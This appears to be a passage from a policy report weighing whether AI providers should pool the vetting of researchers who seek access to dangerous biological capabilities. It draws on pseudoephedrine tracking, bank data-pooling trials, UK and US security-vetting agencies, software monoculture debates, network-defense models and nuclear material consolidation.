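Unlike the launderers in the payments test, American methamphetamine producers changed their habits when pharmacies began pooling their records. Small home laboratories make methamphetamine mainly from pseudoephedrine, a decongestant in cold medicines. Federal law limits how much pseudoephedrine a customer can buy in a day or a month. In many states, an electronic system called NPLEx links pharmacies' sales records and blocks anyone who tries to exceed the limit by going from shop to shop, which is much the same tactic as splitting a project among AI providers.

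*Drug Control* (2013), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs, found that NPLEx blocked about 435,000 purchases in 11 states in 2011 and allowed 15.5 million. But the number of laboratories didn't fall. GAO counted police reports of laboratories, dump sites and equipment in the three states that had tracked sales electronically for longest. In Kentucky, these incidents rose from 442 in 2008, the year tracking began, to 1,758 in 2011. In Tennessee, they rose from 903 in 2006 to 2,326, and in Oklahoma from 223 to 1,006.

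One reason was that producers sent other people to make the purchases, a practice called smurfing. Each buyer stayed within the legal limit, so the pooled records showed nothing wrong. The Tennessee Comptroller's *Methamphetamine Production in Tennessee* (2013) likewise found that producers paid others to buy for them. A box that cost $7 or less could sell for $30 to $100.

Buyers also evaded the system by using false identities. In 2012, a traffic stop in Tennessee led officers to a ring of at least eight people who had used more than 70 false IDs over nine months. They had bought more than 664 grams of pseudoephedrine, and the system had blocked only one purchase, of 2.4 grams. The false names also made the records less useful in court, and some prosecutors preferred to have eyewitnesses before filing charges.

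Once NPLEx blocked purchases over the legal limit, police in Indiana and Tennessee also had more trouble finding suspects. Their previous systems had recorded these purchases without preventing them. Each purchase over the limit was a crime, so it gave officers a suspect and grounds for a search warrant. An AI provider can partly avoid this problem by refusing a dangerous request and still reporting the attempt. It would be reckless to leave a suspected weapon maker with full access just to gather evidence.

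Incidents rose partly because of smurfing, but also because a new method let people make the drug in a single plastic bottle. They might have risen even faster without tracking. Still, later evidence gives little sign that tracking succeeded after a delay. Drug Topics' *Pharmacy tracking has not slowed Tennessee meth production* reports that, two years after Tennessee joined NPLEx, the state comptroller's office found that incidents had not fallen substantially. Tennessee Comptroller (2014) cites a police chief who saw fewer laboratories and less smurfing after local ordinances took effect in 2013, but that is one official's account of one area.

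Oregon and Mississippi went further and required a prescription, which is closer to vetting because a professional judges each person's need in advance. Incidents fell in both states, and Mississippi's fell 66% from their peak. But incidents also fell by more than half in most neighboring states without the requirement. Federal money for cleaning up laboratories ran out for much of 2011, which may have given police less reason to report them. GAO concluded only that the prescription requirement appeared to have helped.

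A vetting body should be harder to fool than a pharmacy. It would have days to check a passport and call an employer, so getting 70 false identities past it would take a lot of work. But identity checks can't expose real scientists who each ask for part of what a group needs. Recruiting scientists to help build a weapon is much harder, though, than recruiting shoppers to buy cold medicine, and any recruit might go to the police.

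### Two dangerous people among 20,000

Attackers who try to look ordinary are hard to find partly because there are few of them. Suppose a vetting body has approved 20,000 researchers, two of whom are malicious. Its detector flags 90% of malicious users (its sensitivity) and 1% of honest ones.

On average, the detector flags 0.9 × 2, or 1.8, of the malicious users and 0.01 × 19,998, or about 200, of the honest researchers. A flagged researcher therefore has a 1.8 / 201.8, or about 0.9%, chance of being malicious. If the false-positive rate falls to 0.1%, there are about 20 false alarms, and the chance rises to about 8%. Even then, more than nine in ten flagged researchers have done nothing wrong, so automatic suspension would be hard to justify.

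Cutting the false-positive rate matters far more here than raising sensitivity. Catching every malicious user would add only 0.2 detections on average. Investigating the 200 false alarms at five hours each would take 1,000 hours, or about half a year's work for one person. If there were that many every month, the body would need about six investigators.

Pooling could reduce false alarms in two ways. First, a central body could combine each person's accounts. If every researcher uses three providers, separate monitoring covers 60,000 accounts and produces about 600 false alarms at the same rate, while combined monitoring could still produce about 200. Second, the body could check usage alerts against its application files. Suppose 90% of malicious users but only 10% of honest ones have something odd in their files, such as an employer nobody can reach, and that this is independent of what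 triggers the usage alerts. If the body investigates only people with both a usage alert and an odd file, false alarms fall from 200 to 20, while expected detections fall only from 1.8 to 1.62.

It is optimistic to assume that the two checks are independent, because a researcher with an unusual career may also use models in unusual ways. The freelance toxicologist who rents a lab bench could easily trigger both.

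The 90% sensitivity is also invented, and a real central body would struggle to measure its own. Even if it caught both malicious users, it couldn't be sure its sensitivity was high, because a detector with 50% sensitivity would catch both 25% of the time, compared with 81% for one with 90% sensitivity. The body also wouldn't know that there had been only two. Staff could test the detector by having colleagues pose as attackers, but colleagues may not behave as real attackers do.

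### Analysis without moving the logs

The easiest way to detect a project split across providers would be to give the vetting body every provider's logs, but there are good reasons not to. A drug company's prompts can reveal which protein it is targeting years before it publishes anything. A provider may not want competitors to learn who its customers are or how often they misuse its models. A central store of logs would also be a much more valuable target for attackers.

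BIS tested several ways to analyze payments without pooling them in readable form. One was homomorphic encryption, which lets computers calculate with data that stay encrypted. BIS wanted to encrypt everything this way, but the encrypted transactions grew too large to process, even with 70 gigabytes of memory. It therefore encrypted only sensitive details such as account identifiers, and used local differential privacy for the payments, adding random noise to each record before sharing it.

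It also tested federated learning, in which each institution trains a shared detector on its own data and passes on only what the detector has learned. The table shows the results for the best machine learning model in each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Launderers found | False alarms, where separate fixed rules give 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Protected data pooled in each country | About 60% | Close to 20 |
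| Protected data pooled across countries | About 75% | About 20 |
| Pooled in each country, with federated learning between countries | About 70% | Under 25 |
| Federated learning only, with no transactions shared | Slightly under 70% | About 60 |

The cross-border pool found about 75% of launderers with privacy-protected data, only slightly fewer than the 80% or so it found without protection. Federated learning alone also found a respectable share, but it left about as many false alarms as machine learning at separate institutions. It could also miss links between launderers at different banks, because no one saw both ends of a transfer. The method that moves the least data is therefore weakest at finding activity split among institutions, and finding such activity is the main reason to pool detection.

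None of these methods guarantees privacy. Whoever holds the decryption key can identify the people in encrypted records, outside information may reveal who is in records with added noise, and attackers can sometimes reconstruct training data from what a detector has learned. BIS's *Project Hertha* (2025), a later study with the Bank of England, explored the simpler protection of using as few pieces of data as possible to find suspicious networks.

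A vetting body could take the same approach, giving each researcher a different code number at each provider so that the providers couldn't combine their records without its help. Every week, the providers would send it a risk score for each code. It would add up the scores for each person and delete the low totals after a few months. For the person with 4 points at each of three providers, a reviewer would see the total of 12 and ask for the relevant parts of that person's three logs, and nobody else's. The body would still learn which researchers use which models and how suspicious they look, which is sensitive information. It would also miss a project if each part looked so ordinary that every provider scored it zero.

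## Would a central vetting body stay well funded and competent?

In the ten-provider example, the central body had only a 4.5% chance of a breach because every provider gave it their whole security budget. In practice, each provider would have a reason to pay less. Even a generous budget wouldn't guarantee good vetting, as the British and American governments have learned from their own vetting services.

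### Why members might pay too little

If one of the ten providers stops paying its one unit of money, the body's budget falls to nine units and the chance that an attack succeeds rises from 4.5% to 5%. In the example, a breach costs each provider 8 units, weighted by the probability of an attack. The provider that stopped paying therefore saves 1 unit and adds only about 0.04 units to its expected loss.

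The other nine providers can make the same calculation. If payment is voluntary, contributions will keep falling until an extra unit would save the provider that pays it a full unit. That happens when the total budget is √(0.5 × 8) − 1 = 1 unit. The breach chance is then 0.5 / (1 + 1), or 25%, the same as each provider had on its own, but now every record is in one place. With ten separate registries and independent attacks, the chance of losing all ten was about one in a million.

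A second unit of money would cut the breach chance to 16.7% and save the ten providers about 6.7 units in total. But whichever provider paid for it would save only 0.67 units, less than the one unit it spent, so no provider would pay.

The providers might not see this as a failure. Their average loss is the same as under separate vetting, and they spend nine units less. A researcher who would otherwise register with three providers is also better off, with a 25% chance of exposure instead of 58%. But the providers don't count the harm to the public if an attacker gains the power to issue credentials for all ten at once.

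The early cuts also do little visible harm. Cutting the budget from ten units to five raises the chance of a breach by less than four percentage points, to 8.3%, while cutting it from five to one adds almost 17 points.

### Slow decisions and needless refusals

Providers that have to use the only vetting body can't switch to another, so the body could let its work get worse without losing any income. Providers would notice slow approvals because their customers would complain, but they might never notice a careless approval.

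The body could also become too strict. If the public would blame it for one disastrous admission but hardly notice a thousand stalled projects, it has a reason to refuse doubtful applicants. Suppose that admitting an attacker does 1,000 times as much harm as refusing an honest researcher. A body that weighed both harms fully would refuse anyone with more than about a one in 1,000 chance of being malicious. If it counted only a tenth of the harm from refusals, it would refuse anyone above about one in 10,000. It could also leave difficult applications unreviewed, which keeps attackers out as well as refusing them does and gives applicants no decision to appeal.

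### Who should pay?

Each source of money gives the body a different reason to make bad decisions.

| Source of money | Main attraction | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|
| Member fees | The companies that benefit pay | The body may try to please its largest members, which want their customers approved quickly |
| Applicant fees | Income grows with the workload | The body earns more from frequent renewals, and if vetters compete, a lenient one attracts more applicants |
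| Government | The body doesn't depend on the companies it serves | Officials can cut the budget or put their own priorities first |

Applicant fees would be hardest on researchers with little money. One participant in Carter and Butchello's project stressed that access should be free or cheap for all legitimate users. Charging the same fee whether or not an applicant is approved would remove one reason to approve people, but it wouldn't help a scientist who can't afford to apply.

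Carter and Butchello's interviewees warned that a shared platform for biological AI tools would be expensive to set up and maintain because of computing, software and user support. Smaller organizations also mentioned legal fees. A vetting body wouldn't have to host the models, so it would avoid much of the computing cost, but it would still need staff to check people year after year. Carter and Butchello ask research funders to pay for new platforms where necessary.

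US national laboratories already have much of the staff and equipment that a central vetting body would need, so they might be able to afford to run one most easily. But some interviewees noted that foreign researchers may not trust a US government host, and many might therefore avoid a body run by the laboratories.

### Britain's single vetting service

In January 2017, the British government merged the Ministry of Defence's vetting service with a smaller one at the Foreign & Commonwealth Office, mainly to improve efficiency. The merged service, UK Security Vetting (UKSV), checks people who need access to sensitive government information, places or equipment. The National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, found in its *Investigation into national security vetting* (2018) that the government had announced the merger without fully considering its benefits, costs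 and risks. Reviews in 2011 and 2013 had concluded that neither service was ready to do the whole job.

The government modeled UKSV on the Ministry of Defence's service, which was finishing fewer than two in ten cases on time for Developed Vetting, the most thorough of the common checks. The other, smaller service was meeting all its targets, although it counted time only from when an application was complete.

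The merger didn't make vetting cheaper at first. UKSV's staff costs in 2017–18 were 17% higher, after inflation, than those of the two old services in 2014–15, partly because new vetting rules had added work. A new computer system had also gone badly wrong at the Ministry of Defence's service three months before the merger. In its first four weeks, 93% of automated checks against police records failed, and officials had to repeat them by hand.

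Performance later became much worse, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023).

| Type of check | Target | Lowest month in 2022 | November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler checks | 85% within 25 days | 15% | 36% |
| Developed Vetting | 85% within 95 days | 7% | 54% |

About 30% of new Developed Vetting cases finished in 2022–23 had taken more than 180 days, compared with less than 4% in 2019–20. Requests had risen by more than half as hiring recovered from the pandemic. UKSV had 877 staff and estimated that it needed 1,145. Its computer system was old and kept failing, and the government had written off £2.5 million spent on an attempt to replace it.

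UKSV caught up partly by neglecting checks on people it had already cleared. It put off most Developed Vetting renewals for a year, although it and its customers recognized the security risk. It had also missed its target for scheduled checks between renewals in every month since April 2018. An overstretched body can easily save time this way because a late renewal, unlike a new recruit's late clearance, doesn't keep an employer waiting. An AI vetting body could similarly extend old credentials without checking whether researchers still worked where they said they did.

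Customers generally complained about the speed of decisions, not their quality. This is only mildly reassuring, since a department may never learn that it has hired a spy, and the National Audit Office didn't examine how well vetting kept spies out. The complaints also suggest that UKSV was under more pressure to decide quickly than to refuse. Ministers wrote to it about delays, but few researchers seeking access to an AI model will have ministers intervene for them.

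In 2023, a parliamentary committee accused the Cabinet Office, which had taken over UKSV in 2020, of failing to resource it properly (Dunton, 2023, *MPs doubt Cabinet Office’s ability to fix security-vetting failings*). UKSV took on more staff and dealt with new cases first. By March 2024, it was again processing new cases within agreed times but was still behind on renewals, the minister Glen told Parliament (Glen, 2024, *Vetting*). Jarvis, a later Cabinet Office minister, said that the recovery program had finished in April 2024 and that UKSV was meeting all its targets (Jarvis, 2025, *United Kingdom Security Vetting*). If the government's own account is right, underfunding can be reversed, but recovery took years.

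### An American system eight years late

The US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) has had far more money. It carries out around two million background investigations a year and is responsible for a new computer system to support them. The Department of Defense began developing the system in 2016, after two breaches compromised sensitive information, including vetting files on more than 22 million federal employees and contractors.

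The department originally planned to finish the system in 2019. It now expects to finish by the end of fiscal year 2027, according to *Personnel Vetting*, Czyz's (2026) testimony to Congress on behalf of GAO. By the end of fiscal year 2024, the department had spent $2.4 billion on the new system and on keeping the old ones running, and it expects to spend another $2.2 billion by 2031. Biometric Update's *Pentagon’s background check overhaul drags into second decade* reports that, according to GAO, maintaining the old systems alone cost $1.3 billion between 2017 and 2024.

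In its latest findings, GAO judged the 2025 cost estimate reliable, after finding the previous one unreliable in 2023. But the schedule still fell short on two of GAO's four standards. DCSA hadn't identified which tasks would delay the whole project if they ran late, and it hadn't analyzed the risks to the schedule as a whole. Program officials replied that this kind of planning didn't suit their method of developing software in small steps.

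There are signs of progress on cybersecurity. GAO's *Personnel Vetting* (2025) reported that only one of GAO's 15 recommendations on the program's management and security remained open, and it concerned management. This is encouraging, but closing the security recommendations doesn't show that the system would keep an attacker out.

Meanwhile, clearances have become slower. In early 2025, the fastest 90% of initial Top Secret clearances took an average of 206 days, against a goal of 114. Automated monitoring of people with clearances was also producing more than 100,000 alerts a quarter, up from about 30,000 in fiscal year 2023. A vetting body for AI would handle thousands of researchers instead of millions of employees, so it could use a much simpler system. Still, closing the providers' own vetting services before the replacement worked would be risky.

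### A company owned by its customers

Invidem was a private attempt at shared checking. Six Nordic banks founded it in 2019 to collect and verify information about business customers, so that each bank wouldn't have to do the same work. Swedbank's *The collaboration of six Nordic banks results in a joint KYC company* (2019) said Invidem was preparing for a commercial launch in 2020, but in March 2022 Vixio's *KYC Utilities* (2022) described its opening as recent. The Vixio headline called such services "useful but expensive".

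Invidem's seventh client, a Swedish fund manager, was the first that wasn't an owner, according to The Paypers' *Bank-founded KYC service Invidem gets its first non-owner client in the Nordics* (2022). Three years after its founding, Invidem therefore still depended almost entirely on the banks that had set it up. BIIA's *Nordic banks agreement on one KYC standard a unique advantage* quotes a warning about this kind of dependence: banks that hadn't invested from the start might feel very differently a year later.

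An AI vetting body could depend on even fewer companies. If OpenAI and Anthropic each paid 40% of its costs, either could cause a funding crisis by leaving, and the body might hesitate to refuse their most important customers.

### Would the usual remedies work?

A compulsory fee would stop members from relying on one another to fund the body. In the ten-provider example, each would still pay one unit, but its expected loss from a breach would fall from 2 units to about 0.4. But a body with guaranteed funding can still lack trained staff. The British government chose the Ministry of Defence's model partly because the ministry had a protected budget. Yet in 2017, the ministry approved extra posts in principle without funding them, because UKSV couldn't fill the ones it had. Replacing a vetting officer took more than seven months. In 2022–23, UKSV expected to refund customers about £5 million,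 mainly because its reforms had stalled.

Published delay rates would let providers and researchers notice problems early. Australia's central vetting agency, AGSVA, publishes its processing times for each level of clearance beside its targets. The British government is less open. In *Government Departments*, Jarvis (2025) was asked what share of Developed Vetting cases had met the 95-day limit in each of the past six months, and replied only that UKSV was meeting its agreed targets.

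A single target can also mislead. Because UKSV's main measure is the share of completed cases that finished on time, completing a long-overdue case makes the figure worse. The body could improve its score by working on easy new files and ignoring the old ones, so it should also publish how many cases are waiting and how long the oldest have waited.

Error rates are harder to publish because the body seldom learns of its errors. It could at least report refusals and successful appeals. Jarvis (2026), in *Cabinet Office*, declined to say how many Developed Vetting applicants UKSV had approved and refused in 2025, partly because the numbers might reveal the government's security thresholds. But the FBI publishes how many people it restricts from handling dangerous pathogens, so some openness is possible.

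Outside testers could look for unreported errors, for example by submitting false applications and trying to break into the registry. The government cases suggest that criticism alone achieves little. UKSV's worst results came four years after the National Audit Office's first investigation, and The Cipher Brief's *A Background Check Logjam Is a National Security Problem* reports that the American system's schedule was worse in 2023 than when GAO criticized it in 2021. Testers would need to report directly to the providers, which could agree in advance to stop accepting new credentials if the body left a serious flaw unfixed.

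Making the body liable for wrongful admissions would give it a reason to be careful, but also another reason to refuse honest applicants. Like a small AI firm, it also couldn't pay for the damage from an epidemic. Leaving liability with the providers would give them a reason to watch the body closely, though some work would be duplicated. Banks already face this problem. Fenergo's *KYC Utilities*, a blog post by a company that sells compliance software to banks, says the European Banking Authority recommended that banks double-check information from a shared service because they remained liable for it.

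Liability also requires a clear record of who decided. UKSV recommended against granting Developed Vetting to the politician Peter Mandelson, but the Foreign Office cleared him anyway, according to Solicitors Journal's *Peter Mandelson’s vetting decision raises concerns*. The Prime Minister was surprised to learn in April 2026 that the Foreign Office could do this. If AI providers can overrule a vetting body, they should have to record their reasons and accept responsibility for the result.

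If providers had the right to leave, the body would have a reason to listen to them. UKSV's customers had no such right, and some complained that they had to fund its reforms without any say in how it spent the money. But providers would be more likely to leave over slow approvals than over careless ones, so the threat could push the body to work faster and make security worse. Each departure would also shrink the budget for protecting everyone else. To reduce both problems, the contract could require a departing provider to keep paying for two years and to move only to a vetter that had passed the same outside tests.

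## When does pooling lower total risk despite creating one attractive target?

Even if the ten providers keep paying and the central body spends all ten units of money on security, it still keeps every researcher's records, and the power to open every model, in one place. Pooling lowers total risk only if it reduces the chance of failure by more than it increases the damage from each failure. Whether it does depends on which failure we consider, who attacks, and whether we care more about the average loss or the largest one.

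### How much worse can one big failure be?

Theft of records is the easiest failure to calculate. Suppose each researcher uses one of ten providers, and each provider holds a tenth of the records. If somebody attacks all ten and each attack has a 25% chance of success, they get 25% of the records on average. An attack on the pooled body has a 4.5% chance of success, but a successful attack takes every record, so the average loss is 4.5%. Pooling cuts the expected loss by a factor of about 5.5.

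This treats ten thefts of 1,000 files as no worse than one theft of 10,000, which may be wrong. A spy with everyone's files can search for the one virologist who is badly in debt, or work out which institutes are studying the same pathogen. Suppose the harm from each theft grows as the number of records stolen to the power γ. If γ is 1, ten times as many records do ten times the harm. If γ is 2, they do 100 times the harm. Counting one provider's records as one unit, the expected harm is:

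Separate vetting: 10 × 0.25 × 1^γ = 2.5

Pooled vetting: 0.045 × 10^γ

The two are equal when 10^γ is 55, or γ is about 1.74. So pooling raises total risk only if one theft of everything does more harm than 55 thefts from single providers. If the body spends only the 5.3 units an ordinary firm would choose, the break-even value of γ falls to 1.5.

The 1.74 figure is slightly biased against pooling because it counts thefts from different providers as unrelated, when an attacker who steals from four providers can combine the files. If the harm depends on the total stolen across providers, the break-even value rises to about 2.6. Nobody has measured γ for vetting records, and it probably depends on what the files contain. Names and expiry dates might have a γ near 1, while detailed project plans could have a higher one.

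For wrongful admission, we can count models instead of records. In the earlier example, where every vetter wrongly admits 5% of malicious applicants, an attacker gets access to half a model on average with or without pooling, so the break-even value of γ is exactly 1. If one general model gives him nearly all the help he needs, γ is close to 0 and pooling cuts the expected harm by a factor of eight. If ten specialized tools are much more dangerous together, γ is above 1 and pooling makes things worse, unless the body also judges applicants better. A body that wrongly admitted only 2% would break even at a γ of about 1.5.

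The risk from stolen issuing power also depends on how many models the attacker needs, but the difference is more extreme. An attacker who needs only one provider's signing key and attacks all ten providers has a 94% chance of getting one under separate vetting, compared with 4.5% if he attacks the pooled body. If he needs all ten keys, his chance is about one in a million under separate vetting and still 4.5% under pooling.

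A stolen key also leaves honest researchers without access until they get new credentials. If all providers and the central body reissue credentials equally quickly, pooling reduces the average share of researchers who lose access from 25% to 4.5%. But if the central body's key is stolen, every laboratory using restricted AI has to stop that part of its work on the same day, perhaps in the middle of an outbreak.

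### Will a bigger target bring better attackers?

These comparisons assume that the same attackers would target either arrangement. Freedom to Tinker (2004), a technology policy blog, described a "monoculture penalty" for popular software, which arises partly because criminals are more likely to attack widely used products. A central vetting body would probably face a similar penalty. An intelligence service that wouldn't bother with a small protein design firm might spend a year trying to get into a registry of everyone with access to dangerous capabilities.

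In the breach formula, α describes how productive each unit of security spending is. Suppose the stronger attackers make each unit one-tenth as effective, so α falls from 1 to 0.1. The chance that an attack on the body succeeds becomes 0.5 / (0.1 × 10 + 1), or 25%. An attack on a separate provider by ordinary attackers is just as likely to succeed, so pooling no longer reduces the expected number of records lost. If γ is above 1, pooling is worse than keeping providers separate.

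Attackers might also try more often. If they attack the body m times as often as they would have attacked each provider, expected records lost are equal when:

α = (2m − 1) / 10

If the body faces twice as many attacks, pooling leaves total risk unchanged when α is 0.3. If it faces four times as many, pooling leaves total risk unchanged when α is 0.7. If it faces more than 5.5 times as many, pooling raises total risk even against ordinary attackers.

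However, these break-even points assume that the stronger attackers would not target separate providers. If they would, we should use an α of 0.1 for both arrangements. An attack on a separate provider then succeeds 0.5 / 1.1, or 45%, of the time, and pooling still cuts the expected loss almost in half. We should count against pooling only the attackers it attracts. There may be few of these for large AI companies, because they already hold model weights and customer data that a foreign state might want, but there could be many for small firms.

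Separate defenses can also push attackers from one provider to another. *Conflict and Networks* (Dziubiński, Goyal and Vigier, 2015), a survey of economic models, describes networks in which each member chooses its own protection and an intelligent attacker chooses whom to attack. A member that protects itself makes its neighbors more likely targets. Members may therefore spend too much as well as too little, since some of the spending only moves the attack elsewhere. For example, a large provider that adds a video call to its vetting may mostly divert impostors to a small firm without one. A central body could compare the risk across all its members and spend where it lowers the total.

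### Lower average losses, larger worst losses

An average hides how the losses arrive. The table uses the original example, in which somebody attacks every registry and the attacks are independent.

| Share of all records stolen | Chance with ten separate registries | Chance with one pooled registry |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 94% | 4.5% |
| At least half | 7.8% | 4.5% |
| At least 60% | 2.0% | 4.5% |
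| At least 80% | 0.04% | 4.5% |
| All | About one in a million | 4.5% |

Pooling is better at preventing small and medium losses, and slightly better at preventing the loss of half the records. Separation is far better at preventing losses larger than that.

Which rows matter most depends on whether the loss is recoverable. An insurer covering thousands of similar registries would want the lowest average loss and choose pooling. A society that sets up one vetting body can't average its losses this way. It may be reasonable to accept many more small thefts to make a total one almost impossible if losing everything could lead to a biological attack. But if a total theft would mainly mean a very bad year of replacing passports and apologizing to researchers, it would be strange to accept an average loss more than five times as high to avoid it.

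The one-in-a-million figure also depends on the ten registries failing independently, which requires that they not share weaknesses an attacker could exploit. Suppose the providers all buy the same applicant-checking software, and it has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that exposes all ten registries. The chance of losing everything under separate vetting is then about 5%, slightly higher than the pooled body's 4.5%, which already includes the risk of flaws in its own software.

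### The argument about uniform systems

Security experts have argued about this problem since the early 2000s, when most of the world's computers ran Microsoft Windows. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) warned that a single attack could spread from one computer to the next because nearly all of them had the same flaws. Backup computers with those flaws would fail too. Geer and colleagues recommended using different kinds of systems. The trade association that published the report had already campaigned against Microsoft's dominance, so it had an interest in this conclusion, though it said the authors had reached it independently.

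Geer and colleagues made an exception to their warning for unique, valuable targets such as military computers and air traffic control, though the warning is often taken as an argument against anything central. Society knows which targets these are and can concentrate its defenses around them, given enough trained people. Geer and colleagues worried more about millions of home computers whose owners knew little about security. A vetting body with expert staff resembles the guarded targets more than the home computers. The ten-provider arrangement may fit the warning better, if the small firms all run the same poorly maintained software.

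In 2007, a workshop of experts considered the opposite policy. The US Air Force planned to have its new desktop computers run virtually identical software. Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, presents the workshop report he wrote with Ken Birman. It divides attacks into three kinds:

- Configuration attacks exploit mistakes in how someone has set up a system.
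- Technology attacks exploit flaws in the software itself.
- Trust attacks use one compromised machine to reach others that trust it.

Uniform software helps against configuration attacks because experts can set up one version carefully and copy it everywhere. If every machine is different, somebody will almost certainly set one up badly. But attackers who can no longer rely on such mistakes will turn to flaws in the software itself, to which a uniform system is especially vulnerable. The workshop's remedy was automated diversity, which randomly changes the internal layout of each copy of a program so that one attack is unlikely to work on all of them.

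*The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) argued that the usual fear of uniform systems was oversimplified, and that uniformity combined with automated diversity was a sensible defense. The argument relies on configuration mistakes being the main weakness. The workshop participants believed this but had no data to confirm it.

Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 report, later moved some way toward this view. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he still considered uniformity dangerous, but he thought the original analysis had underestimated the drawbacks of diversity. One operating system that experts have locked down is much safer than two that less expert staff look after. He also pointed out that computers running the same software differ in their settings, updates and firewalls. The Storm worm, for example, infected at most 10 million of more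 than a billion possible victims. In his view, a little diversity, such as using two kinds of system instead of one, achieves almost nothing.

For vetting, this exchange is a reason to pool where the main danger is badly configured registries at small firms, and a reason not to where it is an unknown flaw in the body's own software. Automated diversity would help a vetting body less than it helps the Air Force. It stops an attack on one desktop from working on thousands of others, but the body has only one registry, so an attacker needs to succeed only once. The defense also often works by making the program crash. Schneider notes that systems have to stay available in combat, and a vetting body would have a similar problem if ten providers were waiting for it to confirm that credentials were still valid.

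### When should a defender protect one hub?

The idea of concentrating defenses around a valuable target has a mathematical version. In *Attack, defence and contagion in networks*, Goyal and Vigier (2014) asked how a designer should lay out and protect a network that an intelligent attacker will study.

In the model, a designer links nodes, such as computers, and divides a fixed amount of defense among them. The attacker sees the result and decides where to strike. In the simplest version, his chance of capturing a defended node is a / (a + d), where a is the attacking force and d is the defending force. The loser's force is eliminated, while a winning attacker keeps his and can move on to neighboring nodes. The network's value rises more than proportionally with the number of nodes that stay connected, so a network of eight is worth more than two networks of four.

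Goyal and Vigier found that the best layout is often a star, in which every outer node connects to one hub and the designer spends the entire defense on that hub. According to Dziubiński and colleagues, the main theorem requires that the designer keep the network connected, that the network have enough nodes, and that the attacking force be a whole multiple of the defending one. In some cases the theorem proves only that the star is very nearly the best. Goyal and Vigier also identify situations where several hubs or disconnected groups do better.

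Dziubiński and colleagues illustrate the result with 12 nodes and four units each of attack and defense. In a star network, the attacker captures four undefended outer nodes and attacks the hub. Eight nodes survive if the hub holds, which happens half the time, and none survive if it falls. If the network's value is the square of the number of connected nodes, its expected value is 0.5 × 8², or 32.

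Now suppose the designer builds two linked hubs and gives each two units of defense. The attacker sends two units against each, so both hubs hold a quarter of the time and both fall a quarter of the time. Otherwise, one falls and the winning attackers move on to the other, which again has an even chance of holding. This leaves eight survivors with probability ¼, four with probability ¼, and none with probability ½. The average value is 0.25 × 8² + 0.25 × 4², or 20, so one hub is clearly better.

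This result depends on two assumptions. If the attackers couldn't move from one hub to the other, two hubs would be worth 24. If the network's value were also just the number of surviving nodes, one hub and two hubs would each be worth four.

Vetting doesn't fit either of the model's assumptions very well. Two vetting bodies can keep their computers separate, so breaking into one need not help an attacker break into the other. Critics of pooling also fear that harm will rise more than proportionally with what is lost, which makes an all-or-nothing outcome less attractive. If attackers can't move between hubs and harm is the square of the number of nodes lost, expected harm is 80 with one hub and 72 with two. The model therefore supports guarding one hub mainly when defenses are scarce and a break-in at one hub leads to a break-in at the next.

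Related models also favor a protected hub only under certain conditions. *Robust Networks*, which uses nearly the same setup, finds that a protected hub works well when defense and attack budgets are small, while large budgets favor denser networks with the defense spread out. Dziubiński and Goyal (2012) find that protecting the center, or everything, is best when defense is affordable and reliable. In their model, attacks on a protected node always fail, which nobody could guarantee for a vetting body.

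*Secure and efficient networks* (Stupak, 2023) gives each node a value that depends on how many direct connections it has. A protected star is then the most secure network but also the least efficient, and usually not the best overall. This inefficiency matters less for vetting, because a provider mostly needs an answer from the central body and rarely needs to contact the other nine providers. It may matter for urgent warnings, which large providers could send to each other directly while small firms got them from the body. Stupak's model often favors a similar compromise when defenses are scarce.

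The vetting body also needs protection from its own members. In *Attack, Defense and Contagion in Networks*, a preprint of Goyal and Vigier's paper, the attacker first captures the undefended outer nodes and then uses them to launch a joint attack on the center. An attacker could likewise start with the small firm's computers, then use the firm's connection to the vetting body. The body should therefore let a provider check whether a credential is valid without letting it search the registry.

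### Fewer places to keep uranium

The United States has tried concentrating the protection of its plutonium and highly enriched uranium. A site that stores enough for a bomb needs armed guards day and night, and a small stockpile needs almost as many guards as a large one. A thief needs only enough for one bomb, so the risk depends largely on the least protected site. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Department of Energy told its sites to prepare for stronger attackers, which made every extra site more expensive to guard.

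The US Department of Energy removed the quantities of nuclear material that needed the heaviest protection from Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico by 2008, and from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California by 2012. At the Y-12 complex in Tennessee, it moved highly enriched uranium from older buildings into a heavily fortified storehouse that opened in 2010.

On July 28, 2012, three peace activists, including an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at Y-12 and reached the outside wall of that storehouse. They painted slogans and splashed blood on it before guards arrested them. The department's inspector general found that guards had responded poorly to alarms and that important security equipment had been broken for some time.

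The thick walls kept the activists out of the building, but three people with bolt cutters don't show whether a trained team could have got in. The intrusion shows that a government can spend a great deal on one site and still have guards who ignore an alarm. It doesn't show that consolidation was a mistake, since there is no reason to think the same guards would have been more alert at five sites. A vetting body would need equipment inspections and surprise tests of whether its staff respond to alarms.

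The nuclear comparison is useful for fixed costs and for the danger of the least protected site, but it fails in several other ways. Livermore no longer has the uranium once it is shipped out, but a provider that sends a file to the vetting body still has a copy until somebody deletes it, so pooling can easily add a target without removing any. A thief can also copy a registry and leave the original in place, so an inventory would find nothing missing.

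Distance also protects uranium. The activists had to walk up to the building, where a guard could arrest them, but an attacker in another country can try to get into a registry every night for a year. If he gets the signing key, he can forge an unlimited number of credentials, whereas a uranium thief has only the amount he stole. Digital systems do have one advantage. A body can revoke a stolen credential or withdraw a key, while stolen uranium stays usable.

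Central digital bodies have failed, as in the theft of the US government's vetting files, disclosed in 2015. In 2011, an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that vouched for the identity of websites, created hundreds of false certificates, including one for Google.

### Pooling some functions and leaving others separate

Providers could set up two or three vetting bodies, or agree on common standards and keep their own records. Both options fall between a single central body and ten separate ones that share nothing. The table compares the main possibilities.

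| Arrangement | What providers pool | Failures it limits | Main remaining danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vetting body | Decisions, registry and issuing power | Impostors who try one provider after another; thefts from poorly protected firms | One stolen key opens every model |
| Two or three bodies, each with its own group of providers | The same functions, within each group | Thefts and forged credentials, which affect only one group | An impostor can try each group |
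| Two or three bodies whose credentials every provider accepts | The same functions, plus acceptance everywhere | Outages, because researchers can use another body | Any one body's failure opens every model |
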